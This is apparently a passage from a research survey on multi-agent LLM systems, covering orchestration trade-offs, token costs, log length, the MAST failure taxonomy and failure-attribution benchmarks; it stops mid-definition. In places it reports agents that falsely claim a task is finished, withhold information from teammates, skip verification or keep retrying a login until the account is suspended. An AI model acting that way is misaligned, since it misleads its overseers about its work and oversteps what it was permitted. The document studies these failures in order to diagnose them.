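Anthropic argues for orchestration because research requires so much reading. One of its tests was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent searched for them slowly, one after another, and failed. In a team, the lead agent divided the companies among subagents, each of which could read many pages in its own context and send back only the names. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

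Yan argues that splitting work among subagents can fail because they make decisions that nobody writes down. Suppose an orchestrator is building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario, the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and the orchestrator has to combine them. Giving both subagents the original request may not be enough, because earlier conversation and tool calls also affect what the request means. Even if both read the full history up to that point, neither can see what the other is doing now, so the bird and the background may still end up in different styles. A single agent avoids this because it bases each action on everything before it. For very long tasks, Yan suggests using a separate model to condense the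 history, but admits that this is hard to get right.

The two positions overlap, since both accept that dividing up reading is safer than dividing up writing. Anthropic says that teams are poorly suited to tasks where agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and that most coding offers less parallel work than research does. Yan does not object to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time used subagents mainly to answer questions and not to write code.

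Anthropic's 90.2% figure is weaker evidence for orchestration than it looks. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about four times as many. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A team that uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent should find more, whether or not an orchestrator directs it. The 90.2% figure also comes from an internal test, so outsiders can't repeat it.

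Ten months later, Yan reported that Cognition had begun to use some teams of agents. In one, a second agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the second agent starts without the first agent's context, because a reviewer that has read the writer's reasons may accept the same mistakes. At least for checking, this goes against Yan's earlier advice to share full traces. In another team, a manager Devin splits a large job among child Devins. This took a lot of work to set up, because managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on and wrote as if the children shared their context. Yan still recommends that only one agent at a time make changes. These are a company's reports on its own product, and Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false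 alarms.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed the advantage teams get from using more tokens. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, task prompts and total reasoning budget, so each team member could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

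In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigns work over several rounds and checks the results. In the decentralised teams, all agents debate with each other. In the independent teams, agents work alone and a program simply joins their outputs, which leaves several unconnected traces and one combined answer. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
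|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The financial tasks divide naturally, with one agent reading company filings, another reading news on regulation and a third looking at operations. Even on these tasks, independent teams reached about 55%, compared with 63% for centralised ones, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came without an orchestrator.

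Crafting is the opposite case. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two agents used up budget without contributing anything.

Over all six sets, centralised teams solved 46.3% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, but the teams took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Debating teams solved slightly more, 47.7%, in 26.1 turns per task, and were the best arrangement for finding facts on the web (+9.2%) and for office tasks (+5.6%). The results for software and command-line tasks are rough because each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 tasks.

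Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The failure rates were much closer, at 63.0% of tasks for independent teams, 53.7% for centralised teams and 53.4% for single agents.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The table fits this only partly. Centralised teams never helped above that level, but below it they helped on one set of tasks, made no difference on another and did harm on a third. When Kim and colleagues accounted for all their data coming from six sets of tasks, the term behind the rule was no longer statistically significant. They still regard the rule as their best-supported finding,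 partly because it gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 further combinations of models and tasks.

The near-zero gain on web search in Kim and colleagues' runs suggests that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from reading more. But those runs averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens, while Anthropic designed its system for research that can exceed a 200,000-token context window. Runs this short would hardly show the benefit of splitting such a task across several contexts.

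Nechepurenko and Shuvalov controlled information even more strictly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 events from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, under five forms of coordination. All five used the same tools and prompt template, and none allowed web search. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference in accuracy between any two forms. A hundred questions are too few to detect small differences, and a planner has little work to hand out when agents can't search the web. The result is a reason to doubt that coordination alone improves judgement, but it has little bearing on research tasks.

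### Which tasks gain from a central planner

A central planner is most useful when agents can work on parts of a task separately, each part requires a lot of reading but yields a short result, and the results affect what to do next. The board-member question has the first two properties, and the travel plans have the third. If the parts are separate but their order never changes, a fixed workflow or a set of independent agents provides much of the benefit with fewer messages. The financial tasks and ODSA both suggest this.

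Dividing a task among agents helps little, or hurts, when each step depends on the exact state left by the last one, as in crafting, or when separately made pieces have to fit together, as in most programming. In these cases one agent should do the writing, perhaps with a reviewer that starts with a fresh context. A single agent with a browser would also suit the baseball question, since it would have the right row in its own context when it answered.

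## Why the conversations grow long

The logs are long mainly because the agents exchanged so many messages. The average message was no longer than a short paragraph. The log of the 71-message run on the baseball question contains 6,368 words, or about 90 per message. Epperson and colleagues also counted a run on a second GAIA question, which asks which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. That run took 90 messages and 7,230 words, or about 80 per message.

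The averages combine kinds of message that differ in length. In the baseball run, one instruction to the Web Surfer, to find the player with the most walks and his number of at bats, has only 23 words. If the other instructions were about as short, the plans, thoughts and workers' reports must have averaged well over 90 words.

### What adds messages and words

The Web Surfer performs one browser action per instruction and then reports back, so each action adds at least two messages. If the team has to search for the 1977 Yankees, open a page, scroll to the batting table and sort it, those four actions take four instructions and four reports, plus any thoughts in the log. The Orchestrator can't combine several actions into one instruction. Some participants in the experiment by Epperson and colleagues tried this by telling the Web Surfer to visit three websites before it answered, but it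 could not.

Code passes through two workers, so each attempt takes four messages: an instruction to the Coder, the program, an instruction to the Computer Terminal, and the program's output. If the program stops with an error, the team repeats all four. Because the Coder rewrites the whole program each time, three attempts at a 60-line program put 180 lines of nearly identical code into the log. Some errors also recur from task to task. Fourney and colleagues started every task in a fresh software environment, so a team that had installed a missing code library on one task had to discover that it was missing and install it again on any later task that needed it.

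Re-planning also adds to the log. By the third stall, the log may hold three instructions and three reports that achieved little. A new plan comes with a reset, so the Web Surfer may have to find the same batting table again. The log keeps the old attempt and gains a revised ledger, a new plan and the second search.

Agents also repeat actions that have already failed. Fourney and colleagues describe a case in which a faulty set-up prevented the agents from logging in to one of WebArena's imitation websites. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. Successful methods are also lost when a task ends, so the agents repeatedly had to rediscover how to find a particular forum thread or user profile.

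Wordy replies lengthen the log without adding messages. One participant wanted only a list of cities but kept getting more. After several rounds of edits, the participant added a line in capital letters forbidding a summary of the whole page.

The conversation grows even longer if workers can also talk to one another. Kim and colleagues tested hybrid teams, in which an orchestrator directs the workers but the workers can also exchange messages. These teams took about 44 turns per task, 515% more than a single agent and far more than the centralised teams. Yet they solved 45.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than the centralised teams did.

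*Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how much text can go into organising the work. Its system designs a team for each puzzle, and an orchestrator then chooses which agent acts next. On three kinds of puzzle, the agents' own problem-solving used 46.4% to 55.5% of the tokens, the orchestrator's choices used 16.9% to 25.2%, and designing the team used most of the rest. The shares would probably differ for a team that reads long web pages.

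### Magentic-One's commonest errors

The team's design makes some of these messages unavoidable, while others come from mistakes. Fourney and colleagues wanted to know which mistakes were common, but reading the logs by hand was too slow, so they had GPT-4o label them. For each task, GPT-4o turned the log into a post-mortem that gave the root cause of the failure and any contributing factors. It then gave each post-mortem a few labels, or codes, of its own choosing. Many codes overlapped, so GPT-4o merged similar ones in batches, repeating this until the list settled or the process reached a limit. Fourney and colleagues built the list from 200 randomly chosen logs and applied it to all the validation tasks from GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena.

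The most common code was "persistent-inefficient-actions", for agents that keep doing something unproductive, such as repeating a failed search without changing the query. The second was "insufficient-verification-steps", for teams that mark tasks as complete without checking the data. The third was "inefficient-navigation-attempts", for agents that click through the wrong tabs and menus. This code was especially frequent on WebArena, but its rank is uncertain because the appendix, where the codes are also supposed to be in order of frequency, lists a failure to use available tools and data ahead of poor navigation.

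Repeated actions and poor navigation make a run longer, but a short log doesn't show that the team worked well. Teams that verify too little tend to have shorter runs because they stop before doing the checks that would have exposed an error.

The codes are weak evidence of how often each mistake occurred. GPT-4o labelled the work of agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o, so it may have missed the same things they did. It also chose the codes from its own post-mortems, so if a post-mortem attributed a failure to the wrong event, the code would be wrong too. Fourney and colleagues don't describe comparing the labels with those of human readers. The final list of error codes also includes "successful-task-completions", and it gives examples, such as a data migration and the revision of manuscripts, that don't resemble tasks from the three benchmarks. GPT-4o may have invented some of these examples.

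### Cost and re-reading

Magentic-One needed dozens of model calls for most problems. Fourney and colleagues estimate that each task took perhaps several US dollars and tens of minutes. The estimate is rough because their formal evaluation did not include money or time.

The cost grows faster than the log because agents re-read old messages before they write new ones. Suppose a run has *n* messages of equal length with *L* words in total, and an agent reads all the earlier messages before it writes each new one. The first message requires no reading, the second requires one message, and the last requires *n* − 1. The number of words read is then

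(*L*/*n*) × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *L*(*n* − 1)/2.

In the baseball run, the agents would have to read 6,368 × 70/2, or about 223,000 words, which is 35 times the length of the log. In the run on presidents' birthplaces, they would have to read about 322,000 words. That is 44% more reading for a log that is 14% longer. If messages stay the same size, doubling their number roughly quadruples the reading.

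This estimate is an illustration, not a measurement of what Magentic-One's models read. It is too high in some respects, since the Computer Terminal writes messages without using a model and workers may not need the whole conversation. It also leaves out the agents' standing instructions, the screenshots and the extra model calls in which the Orchestrator fills in its ledgers, all of which would raise the estimate.

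Developers can reduce the re-reading by clearing contexts, replacing old messages with a summary, or giving workers separate contexts. The table applies each method to an imaginary run with the same number and average length of messages as the baseball run.

| What the agents read | Words read in total |
|---|---|
| All earlier messages, every time | 223,000 |
| The same, but with contexts cleared after message 35 | 110,000 |
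| The last ten messages, plus a 300-word summary of anything older | 77,000 |
| 21 messages in the orchestrator's context and ten in each of five separate worker contexts | 39,000 |

These figures don't count the work of writing the new plan or the summaries, or of copying instructions and results between contexts. All three methods reduce how much agents read by withholding information from them, and none shortens the log for a person who wants to check the whole run.

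*What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes that agents send less. They would share the action they took, the current state and any result that others can reuse, but not their deliberation. Token use also depends on how many agents receive each message. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) compared several ways to connect three agents and found that fixed arrangements used the most tokens, because they sent the full transcript to every agent in every round. A single agent used the fewest tokens but was much less accurate.

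*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which teams read only two or three tokens for every token they wrote. In the formula above, the ratio of reading to writing is (*n* − 1)/2, so ratios of two and three would correspond to runs of five and seven messages. Those teams must have had much shorter conversations than Magentic-One's, or their agents must have seen only part of the history.

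### Longer traces and larger teams

Later collections of traces contain much longer runs, at least by their own counts. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a mean of 156.3 steps and a median of 145. It gives a mean of 22.2 steps for Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failed runs. The two collections divide runs into steps differently and cover different tasks, so these means don't show that runs became seven times longer. In one LongRCA trace, a travel agent records five possible places to stay in a single output, which counts as steps 73 to 77. Counting that output as one message would make the trace four steps shorter. The 71 messages of the baseball run would need to be recounted before they could be compared with the step counts in either collection.

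Few published token counts come from teams in everyday use. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent teams reviewing code in production used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run. Between 29% and 38% of these tokens were context that an agent received but did not act on. The paper's introduction doesn't name the companies or give the number of runs, so the figures are hard to check.

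The most detailed counts from 2026 come from an experiment in *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026). It consisted of 1,902 runs in which up to 16 copies of Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on small artificial programming tasks. In some runs the prompt named one agent as coordinator, but messages did not concentrate on that agent, so these teams worked more like a conversation among equals than like Magentic-One.

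In one task, the agents held different parts of a specification and had to piece it together. Teams of two, four and eight agents exchanged an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages. Much of this growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. Between teams of two and teams of eight, the number of possible sender-and-recipient pairs rose from two to 56, while messages per pair fell from about three to 1.27.

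The specification had only four parts, so four agents in each team of eight had none of it. Across the teams of eight on this task, these agents sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Adding agents to a task that is too small for them can therefore lengthen the conversation without getting much more work done.

The growth eventually stopped. On a longer task with 16 steps in a chain, teams of eight averaged 47.0 messages and teams of 16 averaged 46.8. The larger teams relied more on broadcasts, so the message count understates how much text their agents received.

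Agents used most of the tokens in these runs to re-read earlier text. With eight agents, each run used about 10.5 million tokens of cached context, which is text the model's provider keeps in processed form so that reusing it costs less. When Destefanis and Aste required the agents to coordinate through shared files, this fell to about 6.6 million. An agent can write a file once for several others to read, whereas a direct message reaches only one. The rule also cut the agents' output by about 42% on the specification task. It raised output by about 10% on a task in which each agent passed its result to the next, because those agents were already using files.

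Conversation length can also vary widely when the set-up stays the same. Destefanis and Aste ran the same teams in two sessions with the same prompts and model. On the specification task, one arrangement averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. The baseball question's 71 messages come from a single run, so they show how long such a conversation can get but not how long it usually is.

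## What makes a long conversation hard to follow

A log's length is a poor guide to how hard the log is to follow. Suppose an orchestrator asks the File Surfer for the totals on 40 invoices, one at a time, and then adds them up. The log has 80 messages before the final answer, and they look alike. If the File Surfer answers the 27th request with "total not legible" and the orchestrator leaves that invoice out, a person can find the mistake by looking for the one reply without a number.

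Suppose an orchestrator has to arrange a lunch. It asks one worker whether Ana is free on 4/5, and the worker says she is. It asks a second worker to book a table for 4/5, and the worker says it has. The log has only four messages, and they all look fine. But the first worker checked 5 April in an American calendar, and the second booked a table for 4 May on a British website. A person can find this mistake only by learning how each worker's software reads dates, which isn't in the log.

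Experiments on real runs also suggest that length is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested six automatic methods for finding the step at which a run went wrong. All six did best on the shortest traces, those with up to 63 steps, but accuracy did not fall steadily beyond that. The most accurate method found the exact step in 18.6% of traces with 173 to 220 steps and in 23.6% of those with more than 220. The shorter and longer traces also came from different kinds of task, so something other than length may explain even the better results on the shortest traces.

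### What five developers reported

Epperson and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers, and long conversations were one of the three main complaints they heard. These conversations had 50 to 100 or more messages, which developers had to read afterwards in one text file. Some messages, such as the output of a Python script that an agent had written, were hard to interpret even on their own. The difficulty grew as conversations got longer and involved more agents.

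The developers also said that agents often make a reasonable plan, carry out the first few steps correctly, then get stuck on one step that throws off everything after it. One developer compared debugging the agents to debugging a distributed system, whose parts run on several computers at once. Because a model's output varies, the same error might not appear when a developer runs the team again, so it takes several runs to gain confidence in a fix.

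The sample is small and narrow. All five developers worked at one company and used AutoGen, and two were core contributors to it. Three were research scientists, one was a software engineer and one was an engineering manager. Developers who use other frameworks, or people who use agent teams without building them, might have different complaints. The interviews were also the first stage of a project to build a debugging tool, and the interviewers asked what features such a tool should have. Epperson and colleagues did not measure how long the developers took to find an error. The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers struggle with these logs, but they cannot show how common each difficulty is.

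### Five sources of difficulty

The volume of text can make a long conversation hard to follow. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 150 traces that averaged over 15,000 lines each. Six experts each spent over 20 hours on the work. If they divided the traces evenly, they had about 48 minutes for each one. Reading every line would have meant reading about 300 lines a minute, so they must have skimmed a lot.

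The amount of text also seems to affect automatic methods. Zhang and colleagues split the traces from each of five sets of tasks into thirds by number of characters. On two of the sets, all six methods did worse on the longest third than on the shortest. On VitaBench, one of those two, the method that did best overall scored 41.7% on the shortest third and 11.1% on the longest. The results on the other three sets were less consistent.

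Distance is the number of steps between an error and its first visible effect. If the Web Surfer misreads a table at message 20 and the team uses the figure only in its final answer at message 71, nothing looks wrong for 51 messages. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar distance, from the error to the end of the run. The median was 48 steps, and in 28.4% of traces the distance was more than 100.

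As the number of steps after the error increased, the best method's accuracy at finding it fell from 46.9% to 16.7% on web tasks but rose from 16.3% to 21.4% on travel planning. The content of those steps probably matters too, since a reader can easily skip forty searches on another subject, but forty messages that reuse a wrong figure make it look established.

Agents can also pass errors to one another through handoffs. Participants in Epperson and colleagues' later experiment noticed that, on the baseball question, the agents often returned figures for a famous player instead of the right one. If the Orchestrator names the famous player in its instruction, the answer will be wrong even if the Web Surfer reports his at bats accurately. The error can also start in the Web Surfer's report, if the Orchestrator names the right player but the Web Surfer reads the wrong row.

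Zhang and colleagues examined 80 traces with recorded handoffs, all from programming and command-line tasks. In 41 of them, the error began in a handoff. When they stopped giving their method the earlier instructions, its accuracy on those 41 traces fell from 51.2% to 24.4%, while its accuracy on the other 39 stayed at 28.2%. Although these groups are small, the result suggests that anyone reading a worker's report should also read the instruction the worker received.

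The sender's name can also mislead. In one software run, the entry that annotators marked as the error is listed under Computer Terminal but contains a report from another agent, which claimed to have finished although a required configuration file was missing.

Some errors can't be confirmed from the log because it leaves out information the agents used. An agent's action may depend on a web page, its standing instructions or, as in the lunch example, the date format of a calendar. The log may give a page's address, but the page may have changed by the time anyone looks. With closed products, even more can be missing. Cemri and colleagues checked the answers of Manus, a commercial agent platform, and found that it completed 60% of a set of programming tasks, but they couldn't classify its failures because they didn't have full traces.

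Finally, coordination can fail even when no single message looks wrong. Cemri and colleagues describe a run in which a Supervisor agent had the user's login details and a Phone Agent operated an imitation phone app. The Phone Agent didn't tell the Supervisor that the app required usernames in a particular format, and the Supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing. Checking each message for false statements would not reveal this omission.

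Different coordination failures can also look the same, since an agent that acts without an important fact may have lost it, ignored it or never received it.

### A lodging price that survived several checks

One travel-planning run in LongRCA Bench combines several of these difficulties. A user wanted a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a $1,200 budget. The agents were coordinated as in Magentic-One but used a newer model, Kimi-K2.5, and the trace of the run has 223 steps. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed what happened to the lodging price.

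| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 72 | A search returned several places to stay. It gave prices but not whether they were per night. |
| 73–77 | The lodging agent recorded five places, treating each price as the total for two nights. Step 74 recorded Lefferts Garden at $317. |
| 83 | The lodging agent recommended Lefferts Garden and calculated that $172 of the budget would remain. |
| 86 | The planner assigned the $172 to food and activities. |
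| Later | The verifier approved the budget. After the transport changed, it checked the lodging again and kept the same price. |
| Near the end | The manager found an arithmetic error and cut the allowance for food and activities from $357 to $257. It left the lodging total at $317. |
| 220 | The final itinerary listed Lefferts Garden for both nights, without a price. |

The task came from TravelPlanner, a test that gives lodging prices per night. Two nights therefore cost 2 × $317 = $634. The flights cost $341 + $255 = $596, so flights and lodging together came to $1,230, which is over budget even without meals. When $317 was misread as the price of both nights, the total seemed to be only $913.

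The verifier and the manager could not have found this error by checking the arithmetic, because $596 and $317 do add up to $913. They needed to check the unit, which the search result did not state. The manager's correction also makes the trace more misleading, because it looks like evidence that someone had checked the budget carefully. A person who starts from the final itinerary sees no lodging price and has to go back 146 steps to find where the agent recorded it.

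Which step to blame is still debatable. The human annotators chose step 73 because it is the first record with the mistake, but that step concerns a different apartment, which the team didn't choose. The test's program also failed the plan for violating common-sense requirements and never ran the budget check, so correcting the price might not have made this run succeed.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

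Cemri and colleagues developed MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to classify failures across many systems. They began with more than 150 traces from five systems working on programming and mathematics. Six experts used grounded theory, which means they drew the categories from the traces instead of starting with a list. They labelled whatever went wrong, compared the labels across traces and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in new traces.

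Next, three annotators independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with 15 traces in all. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 94% of decisions and would agree on 50% by chance, *κ* is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88. The annotators averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, and reached 0.79 on traces from two systems, including Magentic-One, that were not used to build the taxonomy.

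These values are high, but the annotators had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. People who have only read the definitions would probably agree less. Agreeing on where a failure began is also harder than agreeing on what kind of failure it was. Pairs of annotators working on LongRCA chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

Cemri and colleagues then used OpenAI's o1 to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a test, o1's labels matched human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most of the 14 failures are absent from any given trace. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, but people had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

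The table lists all 14 kinds with their shares. The examples are invented and use the baseball question.

| Group | Failure | Invented example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | The team answers with the player's walks instead of his at bats. | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying a role | The Web Surfer declares the whole task finished. | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | The Web Surfer opens the same page four times. | 15.7% |
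| | Losing the conversation history | The Orchestrator goes back to a plan that it had already replaced. | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | The team keeps searching after it has confirmed the answer. | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | The Orchestrator begins the task again for no reason. | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | The Coder is asked for "his figures" and guesses which player is meant. | 6.8% |
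| | Drifting from the task | The team starts comparing the players' careers. | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | The Web Surfer sees that the table covers only home games but doesn't report it. | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent | The Coder warns that the table is for 1978, but the Orchestrator uses it anyway. | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | The Web Surfer decides to sort by walks, then sorts by home runs. | 13.2% |
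| Verification | Stopping too early | The Orchestrator answers before anyone has found a batting table. | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | The Orchestrator accepts the figure without checking the player's walks. | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | The Orchestrator "confirms" the figure against the wrong season. | 9.1% |

ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, failed to obey the task when a user asked it for a version of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a new word every day. It wrote a program with a fixed list of words, and did so again when the user explicitly ruled out a fixed list. ChatDev also wrote an unusable chess program, a case of incomplete verification. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. The Phone Agent's failure to mention the username format belongs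 to the middle group.

One run can have several labels, and the percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all the labels, not of all the runs. The figure for repetition therefore doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs contained repeated steps.

The shares also depend on which systems Cemri and colleagues included. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both simulate software companies, account for 760 of the 1,642 traces, and Magentic-One for only 195. Withheld information is also harder to notice than a repeated step, because an annotator must know what an agent had and didn't send, so the figure of 0.85% may be too low.

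### Why better models might not be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove all these failures. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Many failures come from the team's organisation and coordination, not from the limits of individual agents.
2. Organisations of capable people can still fail disastrously if their structure is flawed.
3. A better team design can raise the success rate without any change of model.
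4. Agents fail to share information even when they use ordinary language within the same system, so standard message formats won't solve the problem. Agents have to infer what their teammates need to know, and developers don't generally train models to do this.

They conclude that developers will have to redesign their teams, probably while improving the models as well.

The first premise depends partly on how Cemri and colleagues classify failures. They count disobeying the task and repeating steps as system-design failures, but a better model might do less of both. When they ran the same MetaGPT design with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the GPT-4o version had 39% fewer system-design failures, which suggests that the model affects them too.

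The second premise is an analogy with human organisations. It gives a reason to think strong models could form a weak team, but it can't show how often they will.

Evidence for the third premise comes from an experiment in which Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev but kept GPT-4o as the model. In the original version, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check against the overall aim of the task raised it by 15.6%, or about five of the 30 tasks if the figure is in percentage points. These results show that design matters, but a better model with the old design might have made the same gain.

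The fourth premise is a good argument against relying on message formats, but it also suggests that better models could help, since a model that can infer what a teammate needs to know is better in an important respect. The argument is therefore stronger against models that improve only at solving problems alone than against models that also improve at working together.

### Evidence from 2026

If the argument is right, failed teams should differ from successful ones mainly in how their members work together. Pitre, Hou and colleagues tested a similar prediction in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They studied debates, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models and analysed 3,211 failed debates that had more than one round.

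Pitre and colleagues found recovery failures in 94.9% of these debates. In a recovery failure, the agents have a correction, a better answer or new evidence but don't use it. They found consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone has checked the evidence, in 83.4%. The high rate of recovery failures is largely to be expected, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost always failed to correct something.

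Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. The model that labelled these debates wasn't given their outcomes, and 91.2% of them still contained at least one error. The table shows how often each type of error appeared. It excludes programming tasks, so its figures for failed debates differ from those above.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
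| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the outcome depended on whether the agents recovered from them. This supports the first premise. It also means that a person who reads a failed debate and stops at the first error may have found one that the group could easily have recovered from. The log may also contain the right answer. In 13.5% of debates, an agent in the minority had the correct answer at the start but failed to change the group's answer. Such an agent succeeded in only 5.8% of debates.

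The study gives less support to the idea that redesigning a team will fix these problems. Putting one agent in charge did not significantly reduce failures overall, and neither did giving agents explicit roles or increasing the team from three to seven agents. But giving agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The choice of model made no significant difference to premature agreement, persistent misunderstanding of the question or ignored corrections. That fits the conjecture, but many of the models were small by 2026 standards. Pitre and colleagues also did not test long tasks with many tools, such as those in GAIA, so their results may not apply to teams like Magentic-One.

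*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to single agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. It found that repeated steps were common in both successful and failed runs. For Gemini 3 Flash the rates were 71% and 59%, though the paper doesn't make clear which figure is for the successful runs. Repeated steps are therefore a poor sign that a run will fail, and the paper suggests that some repetition is a normal part of exploring a problem.

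Incorrect verification separated the two groups much better:

| Model | Successful runs with incorrect verification | Failed runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 43% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 94% |

Part of this difference follows from how the label is defined, since an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and accepts it has verified incorrectly. The label also appears in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs. Even so, someone with little time to read a long log would do better to start with the checks than with the repetitions. In the travel-planning run, that would mean finding out what the verifier had compared the $317 with.

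Jha and colleagues' results count against the first premise in its strongest form. Their agents had no teammates, yet they repeated steps and acted against their own reasoning, so a team's organisation can't be the only cause of these failures. The model mattered too, with 36 cases of repetition for Gemini 3 Flash and 86 for GPT-OSS-120B. But even Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, abandoned its stated plans more than half the time.

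In a new design by Jha and colleagues, an ordinary program chose which part of the system to examine next and kept the records, while the model judged one part at a time. The score for getting the diagnosis right in most repeated runs rose sevenfold on average as a result. Jha and colleagues also present overall percentages for the 14 kinds of failure as if they came from their own traces, but the figures match those of Cemri and colleagues, so they should not be taken as independent confirmation.

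Both studies support the weaker claim that design still matters when models improve, but neither tested the conjecture directly. A direct test would mean running the same orchestrated team with an older model and a much stronger one, then comparing which failures remain.

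## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. Researchers test automatic methods by comparing their answers with human labels for failed runs. The scores therefore depend on how the labellers interpreted "caused", and the main collections of labelled runs use different rules for assigning cause.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set out the task of automatic failure attribution and introduced a collection called Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added TraceElephant. A separate group, Zhang, Feng and colleagues, made LongRCA Bench.

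### One run and three answers

In this invented run, a team working on the baseball question has an extra agent, a Checker, whose job is to compare every reported figure with its source.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for the at bats of the 1977 player with the most walks. |
| 2 | Web Surfer | Opens the table for 1978 by mistake. |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Notices the wrong year and asks for 1977. |
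| 4 | Web Surfer | Opens the 1977 table. |
| 5 | Web Surfer | Reports the at bats from the row below the right one. |
| 6 | Checker | Approves the figure without looking at the table. |
| 7 | Orchestrator | Gives the wrong number as the final answer. |

Who&When looks for a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Its definition uses these symbols:

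| Symbol | Meaning | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* | The whole run, a sequence of states and actions *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on | Steps 1 to 7 |
| *φ*(*t*) | The one agent that acts at step *t* | *φ*(6) is the Checker |
| *P* | The probability of each next state, given the present state, the action and the agent | The chance that a click opens the right table |
| (*i*, *t*) | A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* | (Web Surfer, 5) |
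| *Z*(*τ*) | 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds | 1 |
| *ã*ₜ | A correct action that replaces the mistaken action *a*ₜ | Reporting the right row |
| *τ*′ | The run after the replacement, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted | A run that may end with 519 |

The mistake (*i*, *t*) is decisive if Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1, where

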